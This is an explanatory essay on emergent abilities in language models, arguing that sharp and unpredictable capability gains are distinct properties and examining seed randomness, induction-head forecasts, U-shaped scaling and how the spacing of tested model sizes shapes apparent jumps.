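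People's record at forecasting AI progress is mixed. CSET describes forecasting competitions with real money that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, ran over several years. In 2021, participants greatly underestimated how language models would perform on certain tasks in 2022. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. The 2021 failure is therefore poor evidence that this kind of progress cannot be forecast, although the later success may be partly luck. Because the forecasts were for a date rather than a scale, participants had to guess both which models companies would build within the year and what models of a given size could do. Their errors could come from either guess.

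### Fitting a curve after the jump

CSET notes that researchers developed the partial-credit metrics that smooth out some of the jumps after they had already discovered those jumps. CSET considers it an open question whether anyone can predict performance at scales that nobody has tested yet.

It matters when a metric is chosen, because anyone can straighten a rising curve after seeing all of it. For GPT-3's addition scores, for example, one could invent a metric that replaces each score with the logarithm of the size of the model that achieved it, so that 8.4% becomes the logarithm of 13 billion and 80.4% becomes the logarithm of 175 billion. Plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, the new curve is perfectly straight, but it is useless for forecasting, because nobody could have known before testing the largest model that 80.4% was the score to pair with 175 billion. Since the metric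 was built using the largest model's score, the curve's agreement with that score is no evidence that the metric would have helped predict it.

The main dispute in the LessWrong thread was over choosing a reparameterization (a rescaled version of a metric or an axis) in advance. One commenter granted that you can pick one in hindsight, but asked which one you would pick without it. Benchmark designers chose accuracy for reasons unrelated to scaling, and jumps appeared anyway. On this view, the critics of emergence then looked for a different metric for each jump to explain it away.

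A defender of Schaeffer and colleagues replied that giving partial credit for nearly right answers would seem natural even to someone who had never heard of emergence. Researchers may have overlooked it because people don't normally grade students that way. The defender thought accuracy deserved only a slight preference for having come first.

If partial credit is a natural choice, it is less likely that somebody tailored the metric to the result. Token edit distance has no constants to adjust. It uses the models' actual answers rather than rescaling their accuracy scores, so it can distinguish two models that both score zero under exact match, which might help a forecaster. But the forecaster still has to extend the edit-distance curve beyond the small models, convert the result into an accuracy score for a larger model, and write it down before seeing how that model performs.

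The defender predicted that if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score, most benchmarks will keep showing progress without jumps. Another comment asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since their introduction. The challenge is fair, and the defender's prediction would not fully answer it even if it came true, because it is only about the shape of future curves. Somebody could forecast sharpness correctly, by predicting that a curve will have no jump, and still be unable to predict whether the next model will score 30% or 70%.

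Another commenter proposed a better test, which checks whether extrapolating a smooth substitute metric can predict if the model now in training will have a given ability. If it can, the emergence of that ability is a mirage; otherwise, the existence of the metric doesn't settle whether it is. Researchers can also run a version of this test on existing models by hiding the large models' scores from a forecaster, who must commit to a metric and a curve beforehand. If the forecaster tries twenty metrics and reports only the one that worked, the result is again a fit rather than a forecast.

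### Ignorance and chance

Training is partly random, so the same recipe can produce different scores for the larger model. A forecast of that score may fail because the forecaster lacks knowledge that better data or a better method could provide, or because the score depends on chance.

Chance clearly affected the results of the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They trained networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. Runs that differed only in their random seed split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in a counting task, where they trained networks with 250 seeds per network size on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of 60.

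For addition, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as a success if it got at least 20% of the longer sums right. As they made the networks wider or deeper, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, even at the sizes where the most common score jumped. The one abrupt change in depth came between two layers and three, where successful runs first became common enough to form a separate group. Networks below a minimum size failed with every seed. Above that size, success depended partly on chance and became more likely as the networks grew.

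A scaling curve can jump even when the odds of success improve gradually, because researchers usually train only one model per size. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 had a large jump, while the curve for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. Seed 93 does not itself favour jumps, because a seed produces unrelated starting points in networks of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of separate random draws, and a jump appears when one model falls in the failing group and the next larger one falls in the succeeding group.

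Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and their chances of success, from smallest to largest, are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first success is most likely to come at the middle size, but the probability is only 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. It is 27% for the next smaller size and 22% for the next larger one. Even someone who knew all five chances would therefore probably predict the wrong threshold scale. In about 40% of such experiments, at least one model would fail even though a smaller one had succeeded.

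Training large language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing ones. They took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and did this 80 times for each mixture.

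The 500-million-parameter model's results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture. At 5%, most of the 80 runs scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions.

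The smaller model's runs with 10% MMLU questions still fell into groups, as the addition runs had, when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU answers, so the split is not a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. A statistical test gave a probability below 0.1% that a single group would produce such an uneven pattern. The distribution of training loss across the Qwen2.5 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. A forecaster could therefore predict a run's training loss closely and still not know whether the model could answer multiple-choice questions.

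The evidence from Qwen2.5 is weaker than the evidence from addition. Many of the "successful" runs scored close to 25%, so they had mainly learned to pick one of the four options, not the right one. The runs also reset only the last layers of a finished model instead of training it from scratch, and the models are tiny by current standards. People outside the companies that train the largest models are unlikely to see even two full runs that differ only in their seed, so we don't know how much of those models' unpredictability is due to chance.

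Where runs with different seeds do split between high and low scores, even a forecaster who knows the exact distribution of scores at every size can't reliably predict what a particular run will score. Suppose that at some size half of the runs score 0% and the other half 90%. A forecast of the average, 45%, would be 45 points off every time, while a forecast of 90% would be exactly right half the time and 90 points off the other half. More results from smaller models wouldn't help, since the forecaster already knows the distribution. The forecaster can correctly say that the next run has a 50% chance of scoring 90%, but one run can't show whether that probability was right. Checking it would take many runs, or many such forecasts about different abilities, to see whether events with a forecast probability of 50% happen about half the time.

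"Chance" here depends on what the forecaster knows. The developer can choose the seed before training, and in principle the seed and the rest of the training procedure determine the result. But Zhao and colleagues learned which seeds succeeded only by training the networks, and observing a result by training the target model doesn't count as forecasting it.

Real forecasters are worse off than the perfect one because they don't know the distribution either. If a developer's only model of a given size fails at a task, models of that size may be unable to acquire the ability, or they may have a 10% chance of acquiring it. In the latter case, the developer would have to train 22 models to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Training that many small models is often feasible, and it could reveal that an ability can be acquired well before most runs acquire it.

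## Why neither property implies the other

When Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities "thus" cannot be predicted, they infer unpredictability from the shape of a scaling curve. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Smaller models do not have the ability.
2. Larger models have it.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

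The argument also needs the premise that the forecaster sees only the smaller models' scores on the task, which are flat, and assumes they will stay flat. The conclusion then follows, because the forecast is near chance and the larger model's actual score is well above chance.

### When the missing premise is true

Wei and colleagues come close to stating this premise. They say that extrapolating a scaling law, which they explain here as consistent improvement in performance, would not have directly predicted emergent abilities. Models that all score near chance show no improvement to extrapolate. But they also describe the change as one that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems". Flat scores alone don't support this much stronger claim, because someone examining a small model could also look at its near misses, its loss or its internal workings.

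Forecasters do sometimes assume that flat performance will stay flat as models scale up. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, using about eight times as much training compute, so extending GPT-3's flat line would have given the wrong forecast.

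A sharp change can be predictable if the forecaster measures something that improves steadily before it. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a 1-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Suppose the athlete jumps 85 centimetres and gains 5 centimetres a month. A coach who records only whether the athlete clears the hurdle sees repeated failures and has no reason to expect success. If the coach measures the height of each jump instead, they can predict that the athlete will clear the hurdle in about three months. The change from failure to success is equally sharp in both cases.

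Barak doesn't think this makes every ability predictable. For many real tasks, especially reasoning, we may not know what corresponds to the height of the jump until some model has solved the task. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers improved before the scores did, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Forecasters can also avoid extrapolating a flat trend by looking at other families of models. By Wei and colleagues' estimates, GPT-3's arithmetic began improving sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs of training compute and LaMDA's at about 10^23. A forecaster with GPT-3's results could have expected LaMDA to improve suddenly too, but would have misjudged the threshold by a factor of five. Such estimates can also be badly wrong. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, GPT-3 and LaMDA were close to chance with 175 and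 137 billion parameters, while PaLM beat chance with 62 billion.

An ability can also be unpredictable without being sharp. The ability described earlier stays at zero up to 10 billion parameters and then gains a third of its final value with every tenfold increase. A forecaster who has tested models up to 10 billion parameters and extends the flat line will predict zero at 100 billion, and will be wrong by a third of the final score. The forecast fails because the scores were flat up to 10 billion parameters, and it would fail whether the later rise took one tenfold increase or three.

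### The four combinations

If sharpness and unpredictability are independent, all four combinations should be possible. The table gives an everyday example and a language-model example of each. Each entry assumes a particular forecaster.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp** | Water boiling; the formation of induction heads during training | An earthquake; GPT-3's three-digit addition, if the forecaster extends the small models' scores |
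| **Gradual** | A candle burning down; loss under a scaling law | The spread of a new product with an unknown number of buyers; U-shaped scaling, if the forecaster extends the initial fall |

Some changes are gradual and predictable. A candle that has burned down 2 centimetres in the last hour will probably burn down another 2 in the next, and developers can similarly forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small models. Other changes are sharp and unpredictable. An earthquake releases within minutes strain that has built up over many years, and seismologists can estimate the odds of one over the coming decades but can't name the day. GPT-3's ability to add also improved sharply, and anyone extrapolating from the scores of the models below 13 billion parameters would have missed the jump.

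Sharpness doesn't imply unpredictability, because someone can correctly forecast a sharp change. Nor does a change have to be sharp to be unpredictable, since people may be unable to forecast a gradual one.

### Sharp and predictable

When water boils at sea level, it turns into vapour about 1,600 times less dense. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, use boiling to illustrate how smooth forces between molecules can produce a sharp change in the whole. This sharp change is still predictable, since we know that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C on a mountain 3,000 metres high.

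We can predict when water will boil because people have watched it boil and measured how the boiling point depends on pressure. Someone who had only measured the density of water between 20 °C and 80 °C, where it falls by less than 3%, would probably expect water at 120 °C to be only slightly less dense. A forecaster who has only seen flat scores is in the same position. Cooks can rely on past experience and don't need what the review *Emergence* calls logical prediction, which means calculating a property of the whole from knowledge of its parts and their interactions.

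Developers often have no past experience of the ability they want to forecast, so a case from language model training is more useful. Language models are usually transformers, networks with many attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more probable.

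An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token information about the one before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head can then find the token that followed it last time and copy it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2022 experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the network's design. Single-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. This suggests that models normally can't learn to do this until the previous-token head forms, so that head would be a natural thing to watch for advance warning.

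The ability to copy emerges sharply in Pythia models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested checkpoints of these models on repeated random sequences. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models had almost no ability to copy. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, they copied very well.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on two settings that developers choose before training starts. One is the batch size B, the number of text passages the model processes before each update of its parameters. The other is the context size C, the length of those passages in tokens. Their formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form is

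tokens = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size delays the change by about 55%, measured in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the formula's results and the observed timings was 0.986.

A correlation that high can still leave sizeable errors, because correlation measures whether two quantities rise together, not how far apart they are. Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, and for those values the formula predicts the change at about 820 million tokens. In Howe's tests, the change came somewhere between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. The two papers measure the change differently, which may explain part of the gap. The formula still predicts the timing to within a factor of three before the model is trained.

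The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, but runs that differ only in their seed form induction heads at somewhat different times. Howe tried to forecast these differences in 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. The models learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Howe recorded when each run's previous-token head passed a fixed level of strength and treated this as a warning that the run would learn to copy.

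The runs set off the alarm in almost the same order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median alarm came 975 steps before the change, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none set off the alarm.

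Training loss ranked the runs just as well. Howe picked the loss level that worked best in hindsight, and the order in which runs fell below it also had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the order of the changes. But the runs crossed that level a median of only 50 steps before the change, and at least one crossed it 25 steps after. A rule can therefore rank runs almost perfectly even if it triggers while the change is already happening, when a warning is of little use.

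Before training any new models, Howe fixed the rule that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. In a blind test on 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training text, all 10 changes fell inside the forecast interval. In another, on 10 runs with a different artificial language, 9 did. These are real forecasts, unlike a curve fitted after the jump, but they are less impressive than they may sound because the original 30 runs differed so little. Guessing 6,525 steps every time, without the alarm, would never have been off by more than 875. The alarm narrowed a range of 1,750 steps to an interval of 300.

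Howe also reports two failures of the rule. In a language where attending to the previous token helps even without repetition, the alarm went off for all 10 models that could not learn to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour. Halving the learning rate (the size of each update) or the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the change, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the change would happen. A proportional rule, under which copying appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, fitted the earlier runs and held in all 5 runs of a further blind test.

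Howe predicts a model's later behavior from earlier stages of the same training run, whereas the dispute about emergent abilities is over what can be learned about large models from small ones. Training compute grows during a run, but a method that works from one stage to the next may not work from one model to another. Howe's models are also tiny, and the method requires a known precursor, which most abilities people worry about don't have. The experiment still shows that a sharp change can be predictable, which refutes the general claim that sharpness makes forecasting impossible.

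Successful forecasting in such cases depends on watching the right quantity. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The statistics of the words it produced changed abruptly early in training, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual that would have revealed the change, even afterward.

### Gradual and unpredictable

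Slow change can be hard to forecast because the early part of a curve may not reveal where it will bend. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper said that it should be extremely hard to predict an S-shaped curve before its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Suppose a new kitchen appliance spreads through a country along one of these two curves, where t is the number of years since its launch:

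A = 100/(1 + exp(−0.3(t − 20)))

B = 50/(1 + exp(−0.3(t − 17.7)))

Under A, every household will eventually own one, and under B only half will.

| Year | Owners under A | Owners under B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 15 | 18% | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 33% |
| 25 | 82% | 45% |

Both curves take almost 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final rise, so neither is sharp. After 10 years, they differ by only about a fifth of a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary household survey to detect. Even if a manufacturer knew that sales follow an S-curve and how fast the early growth was, it couldn't tell whether 45% or 82% of households would own the appliance in year 25. This is because the early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential, and a lower ceiling combined with an earlier midpoint gives almost the same exponential.

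Language models provide a more striking case, where the trend among small models points in the wrong direction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake as instructed, while larger ones more often correct it.

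Extending these downward trends to larger models would often have given wrong predictions. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest version of PaLM took about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell and then rose as models grew, which they call U-shaped scaling. Performance kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues also found that performance rose and then fell on a task where the model must ignore instructions hidden in its input.

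Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier one, so they score below chance, while the largest models ignore it. The researchers call this explanation speculative and didn't test it.

PaLM's results are better evidence of unpredictability than of gradual change. They come from only four model sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before, so the upturn could have been steep. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, provide more detail, with 56 models that span a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. They studied six multiple-choice tasks, including the exam benchmark MMLU, on which accuracy is roughly flat and then rises sharply.

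Instead of looking only at the total score, Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty. For each question, they calculated

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct option, relative to the other options. The score is 0 for a model that is certain of the right answer and −1 for one that is certain of a wrong one. They averaged each question's score over the models below the emergence threshold, ranked the questions by this average and divided them into groups.

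As models scaled up, performance on the hardest group of questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest group improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the total score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions turned upwards for the second time. A forecaster might therefore be able to use the trends within the groups even while the total is flat.

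One of the hard questions is about where heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave the correct answer an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", as the distractor explanation predicts. But they also gave 29% to another wrong answer, so overlooking the negation can't be the full explanation.

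Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. The smallest models spread their probability fairly evenly over the options, so all questions start with similar scores. As models become more confident, they do badly on some questions and well on others, and Wu and Lo based the labels "hard" and "easy" partly on those results. The groups would therefore diverge somewhat even if the models were only becoming more confident in their guesses. The sorting doesn't determine the results of models above the threshold, however, because Wu and Lo left those models out of it.

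Wu and Lo used the split to make forecasts with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. It divides the questions into three groups and, using only models below the threshold, fits a parabola to the scores on the hard questions and a degree-5 polynomial to those on the easy ones. It then extends both curves to larger models, averages them and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an S-curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration.

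These forecasts are less convincing than Howe's blind tests. Wu and Lo identified each threshold by eye from the full curve, so they knew where the rise began when they decided which models to leave out. They also chose the two kinds of curve based on the shapes they had observed. A forecaster working before the rise would have had to guess both the threshold and the kinds of curve. Three tasks without emergence didn't show the opposing trends. This supports Wu and Lo's explanation of the flat scores, but it also means the method's curves don't suit every task.

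The hard questions are still a good example of a gradual change that simple extrapolation gets wrong. Wu and Lo's parabolas, which bend slowly, either matched the larger models' scores on these questions or came out somewhat too low. Extending the initial fall in a straight line would have predicted ever worse performance, but someone who expected a U-shape could have got the direction right from the same data. The rise in MMLU's total score is equally sharp whether one misses it by extending the flat line or predicts it by splitting the questions by difficulty.

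### Losing the warning and losing the date

The two claims about hacking from the LessWrong thread differ only in predictability, since the sudden jump comes at 10^28 FLOPs in one and at an unforeseeable level in the other. The second is more worrying because people who have to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, would not know what level of compute they must be ready by.

Sharpness shortens the time between the first signs of an ability and the full ability. Suppose the training compute of the largest models grows fourfold every year. If hacking performance goes from 10% to 90% of its final level while compute doubles, defenders have six months between those levels. If the same rise takes a hundredfold increase in compute, they have more than three years. Sharpness also makes tests during training less reassuring. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, if an ability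 can appear after a little more training, testing a model partway through is weak evidence of what the finished model can do.

If the largest model so far took 10^27 FLOPs to train, then under the first claim defenders have about 20 months until models reach 10^28. The forecast doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If it might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the ability could arrive nine or ten months early or late, and defenders could plan for the early date. Under the second claim, the ability is unpredictable, so defenders have no date to plan for. They might prepare too late or spend years guarding against an ability that is still far off.

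Sharpness and unpredictability are each easier to deal with alone than together. If defenders have a reliable date for a sharp ability, they can start work before models show any sign of it, so its sudden arrival does less harm. Without a date, they can still respond to the first signs if the ability develops slowly, provided that somebody is testing for it and that performance doesn't fall before it rises. When an ability is both sharp and unpredictable, defenders have no date and little time after the first signs. In the doubling example, any preparation that takes longer than six months would have to begin before anyone knew it was needed.

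## How the spacing of tested model sizes affects both criteria

Defenders who wait for the first signs of an ability can see them only in trained and tested models. Most model families contain a handful of sizes, often far apart. Spacing, the ratio in scale between one tested model and the next larger one, affects both how sharp a rise looks and how far ahead a forecaster has to predict.

### Thresholds as intervals

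The smallest GPT-3 model that adds three-digit numbers clearly better than chance has 13 billion parameters, and the next smaller one has 6.7 billion, so the threshold scale lies between the two. Accuracy reaches 50% somewhere between 13 billion parameters, where it is 8.4%, and 175 billion, where it is 80.4%. The published scores can't narrow this range further.

Other model families have smaller gaps. PaLM's sizes are about eightfold apart and LaMDA's, according to Wei, about twofold. The safest single guess for a threshold is the geometric mean of the sizes on either side of it, which is about 48 billion parameters for sizes of 13 and 175 billion. This guess is off by at most a factor equal to the square root of the ratio between those sizes.

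| Family | Neighbouring sizes | Spacing | Largest error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Each about twice the last | 2 | Factor of 1.4 |
| PaLM | 62 and 540 billion | 8.7 | Factor of 3.0 |
| GPT-3 | 13 and 175 billion | 13.5 | Factor of 3.7 |

Researchers usually report an ability's threshold as the size of the smallest tested model that shows it. Wei and colleagues, for example, reported 540 billion parameters for success on Word in Context, based on PaLM. The next smaller PaLM model has 62 billion parameters, so the true threshold could be anywhere between the two sizes. This practice can also create apparent differences between model families. If GPT-3 and PaLM both acquired an ability at 100 billion parameters, the reported thresholds would be 175 billion for GPT-3 and 540 billion for PaLM.

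Some differences between model families are too large for the spacing of tested sizes to explain. On the 14 BIG-bench tasks where PaLM succeeded at a smaller size than LaMDA, PaLM's thresholds are at most 62 billion parameters and LaMDA's are above 137 billion, so the ranges where the thresholds could lie don't overlap.

When success depends partly on the seed, as in the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, such an interval describes only one series of training runs.

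### One curve, sampled four ways

The hypothetical curve from the discussion of sharpness can show how spacing matters when the ability itself stays the same. Its score reaches 50% at 32 billion parameters, and its transition width is 5.4. Suppose developers train models from 100 million (10^8) to a trillion (10^12) parameters, with each model larger than the last by a factor of 10, 10^(1/2) (about 3.2) or 10^(1/4) (about 1.8). The table's last row also uses a factor of 10 but starts at 320 million parameters, which shifts every size by half a step on a logarithmic axis.

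| Spacing | Models | Largest step in score | Breakthroughness | Transition width, judging by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 21 | Below 10 |
| 3.2 | 9 | 0.45 | 31 | Below 10 |
| 1.8 | 17 | 0.32 | 162 | Between 3.2 and 10 |
| 10, shifted | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | Below 100 |

As the tested model sizes get closer together, the largest step between neighboring sizes falls from 0.91 to 0.32, so the curve looks less sharp. But the same curve looks sharper when measured by breakthroughness, the total rise divided by the square root of the median squared step, which grows from 21 to 162.

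Finer spacing raises the sharpness measure from 21 to 162 because the measure divides the total rise in score by a typical step, which is the square root of the median squared step. Tenfold spacing gives four steps, of 0.0001, 0.047, 0.905 and 0.047. For an even number of steps, the median is the mean of the middle two squares. Both middle steps here are 0.047, and the total rise of 1 divided by 0.047 is 21. The finest spacing gives 16 steps. Only four of them lie between 10 and 100 billion parameters, where nearly all of the rise occurs, and the other 12 lie on the almost flat parts of the curve. The middle two steps are therefore 0.0019 and 0.0085, which makes the typical step about 0.006 and the measure 162.

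Some of this growth would happen with any curve. A straight line's breakthroughness equals its number of steps, so it would rise fourfold, from 4 to 16, while the example curve's rises nearly eightfold. Halving the spacing on the logarithmic axis once more would raise the example curve's breakthroughness to about 465, and there is no upper limit. A researcher who compares breakthroughness across families with different numbers of models is therefore partly comparing how many models each developer trained.

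Shifting the sizes has an even larger effect on the verdict. Developers with the original tenfold spacing see the score rise from 5% at 10 billion parameters to 95% at 100 billion. Developers with the shifted sizes have a model at 32 billion, the midpoint of the rise, so they see scores of 0.2%, 50% and 99.8%. The largest step drops from 0.91 to 0.50 and breakthroughness from 21 to 2, although both groups tested the same ability and spaced their models tenfold apart.

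Of the three measures, only transition width doesn't depend on the spacing, but the spacing limits how well it can be estimated. If the score never falls as it goes from 0 to 1, tenfold spacing shows only that the width is below 10, or below 100 with the shifted sizes, so even an instantaneous jump would fit the results. Only the finest spacing puts a useful lower limit on the width, because it includes models at 18 billion parameters, where the score is already above 10%, and at 56 billion, where it is still below 90%.

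Published curves resemble the table's coarse rows. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that with only five models across many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-curve can look discontinuous. They pool public models from many families to fill the gaps. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise list testing too few large models among the causes of apparent jumps. They couldn't check this cause in GPT-3 because the public interface offered no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

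### When the spacing hides a jump

Wide gaps can also make a sharp rise look unremarkable. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) looked for emergent abilities in CodeGen1-Multi, a family of code-writing models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The models fixed bugs, translated code between programming languages and wrote short descriptions of code changes, with 100 test cases for each task. For each metric, the researchers fitted a straight line to the four scores, with parameter count on a linear axis. They had decided before testing to count an ability as emergent if the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were on average more than 0.10 from the line.

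One study found no evidence of emergence, but it limits this conclusion to the four model sizes it tested, since larger, smaller or intermediate models could be trained. This limit matters in its worked example on bug fixing, where the three smaller models produced no exact fixes and the largest produced one in 100 cases. These scores can't show whether the ability would appear suddenly or gradually in larger models, because it has hardly appeared at all.

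Their test would also miss most jumps at the largest size. If the three smaller models scored 0 and the largest scored 0.8, the average distance from the fitted line would still be just under 0.10. The largest model has more than twice as many parameters as the next largest, so it is far from the others on a linear axis, and the line can slope up and pass close to its score.

GPT-3's three-digit addition, the standard example of an emergent ability, would also fail this test. A straight line that rises by 0.46 percentage points per billion parameters misses GPT-3's eight scores by an average of 0.7 points. Seven of the eight models have 13 billion parameters or fewer and are close together at one end of the axis, so nearly any set of low scores followed by one high score would lie close to some line. So the close fit is not evidence that accuracy rose steadily between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

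### Few models and long forecasts

Forecasting the largest model's score from smaller models in its family requires extrapolating at least across the gap between the two largest models. That gap is a factor of 13 for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), 8.7 for PaLM (540 billion), and about 2 for LaMDA. Training more GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters would provide more data for the forecast but wouldn't narrow the gap.

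The example curve shows how much the spacing of model sizes matters. Suppose a forecaster predicts the score of the 32-billion-parameter model, which is actually 50%, by extending a straight line through the two largest models below it on a logarithmic axis.

| Spacing | Models used | Forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 million and 3.2 billion | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 and 10 billion | 9% | 41 |
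| 1.8 | 10 and 18 billion | 32% | 18 |

The target and the method are the same in each row. If errors of up to 20 points are acceptable, the score is predictable with the finest spacing but not with the other two.

A forecaster also has to choose a kind of curve, and a few scores aren't enough to identify the right one. Suppose three models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters score 0%, 0% and 4.7%, and the target model has 100 billion. One option is a hinge, which stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line when model size is on a logarithmic axis. The scores show only that the threshold is between 1 and 10 billion parameters. A hinge that starts to rise at 1 billion predicts 9.5% for the target, while one that starts at 8 billion predicts 54%. The example curve also fits the three scores, apart from rounding, but predicts 95%.

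A fourth model with 3.2 billion parameters would score about 0.2% on the example curve. This would nearly rule out hinges that start below 3.2 billion, whose forecasts are all under about 14%, but forecasts of 54% and 95% would both remain possible. Real forecasters often have the same problem. Ruan and colleagues note that families of openly available models usually include only three to five sizes, which they consider too few for reliable predictions. An S-curve with an adjustable midpoint, steepness and ceiling has three free numbers, so fitting it to three models would leave no score to test it against.

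### Would dense sampling remove emergence?

If gaps between tested model sizes make curves look abrupt, one might argue that the gaps are the only cause of the abruptness, and that testing enough sizes in between would show smooth improvement. This objection is behind the comparison of models with 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 parameters.

We can make the largest step on any continuous curve as small as we like by testing model sizes that are closer together. The example curve is steepest at its midpoint, where it rises 150 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. If each model were 1.5% larger than the last, no step would exceed about one point, though covering the range from 100 million to a trillion parameters would take around 600 models. The objection is therefore right that a large difference between two neighbouring models does not prove a discontinuity.

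But the 600 models would still show a transition width of 5.4. Dense sampling lets us measure how steep the curve is, and it may turn out to be quite steep. An ability that rises from 10% to 90% while scale doubles is sharp by any ordinary standard, even if someone trains a hundred models within that doubling.

The objection also depends on the assumption that neighbouring sizes perform similarly. Zhao and colleagues found runs that split into failures and successes. In such cases, a densely sampled curve with one run per size would zigzag between the two groups near the threshold.

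Some measures of scale don't allow dense sampling. In the addition experiment, a group of successful runs first appeared when networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Both counts are whole numbers, so there are no sizes to test between two and three layers, or between one and two heads.

Wei replies that developers don't have such finely spaced models in practice, and that even if they did, they couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. This reply shifts the argument from sharpness to unpredictability, and it is correct for a forecaster who has seen only the flat part and extrapolates from it.

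However, the spacing affects how much of the rise a forecaster sees. The example curve passes 1% at about 5.4 billion parameters, a factor of six below its midpoint. A forecaster with finely spaced models would see accuracy rise from 1% to 5% to 14% well before it reached 50%. With the shifted tenfold sizes, the last score before 50% is 0.2%, which is easy to mistake for zero. Fine spacing therefore gives some warning, but only once the rise has begun.

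Wei also concedes that most tasks trivially meet the definition of emergence if the smaller models are small enough, since a model with one or two parameters can only guess. Tal Linzen had suggested specifying a model size below which the ability must be absent. That would make claims of emergence easier to compare, because adding a few tiny models to a family could no longer make an ordinary improvement count as emergent.

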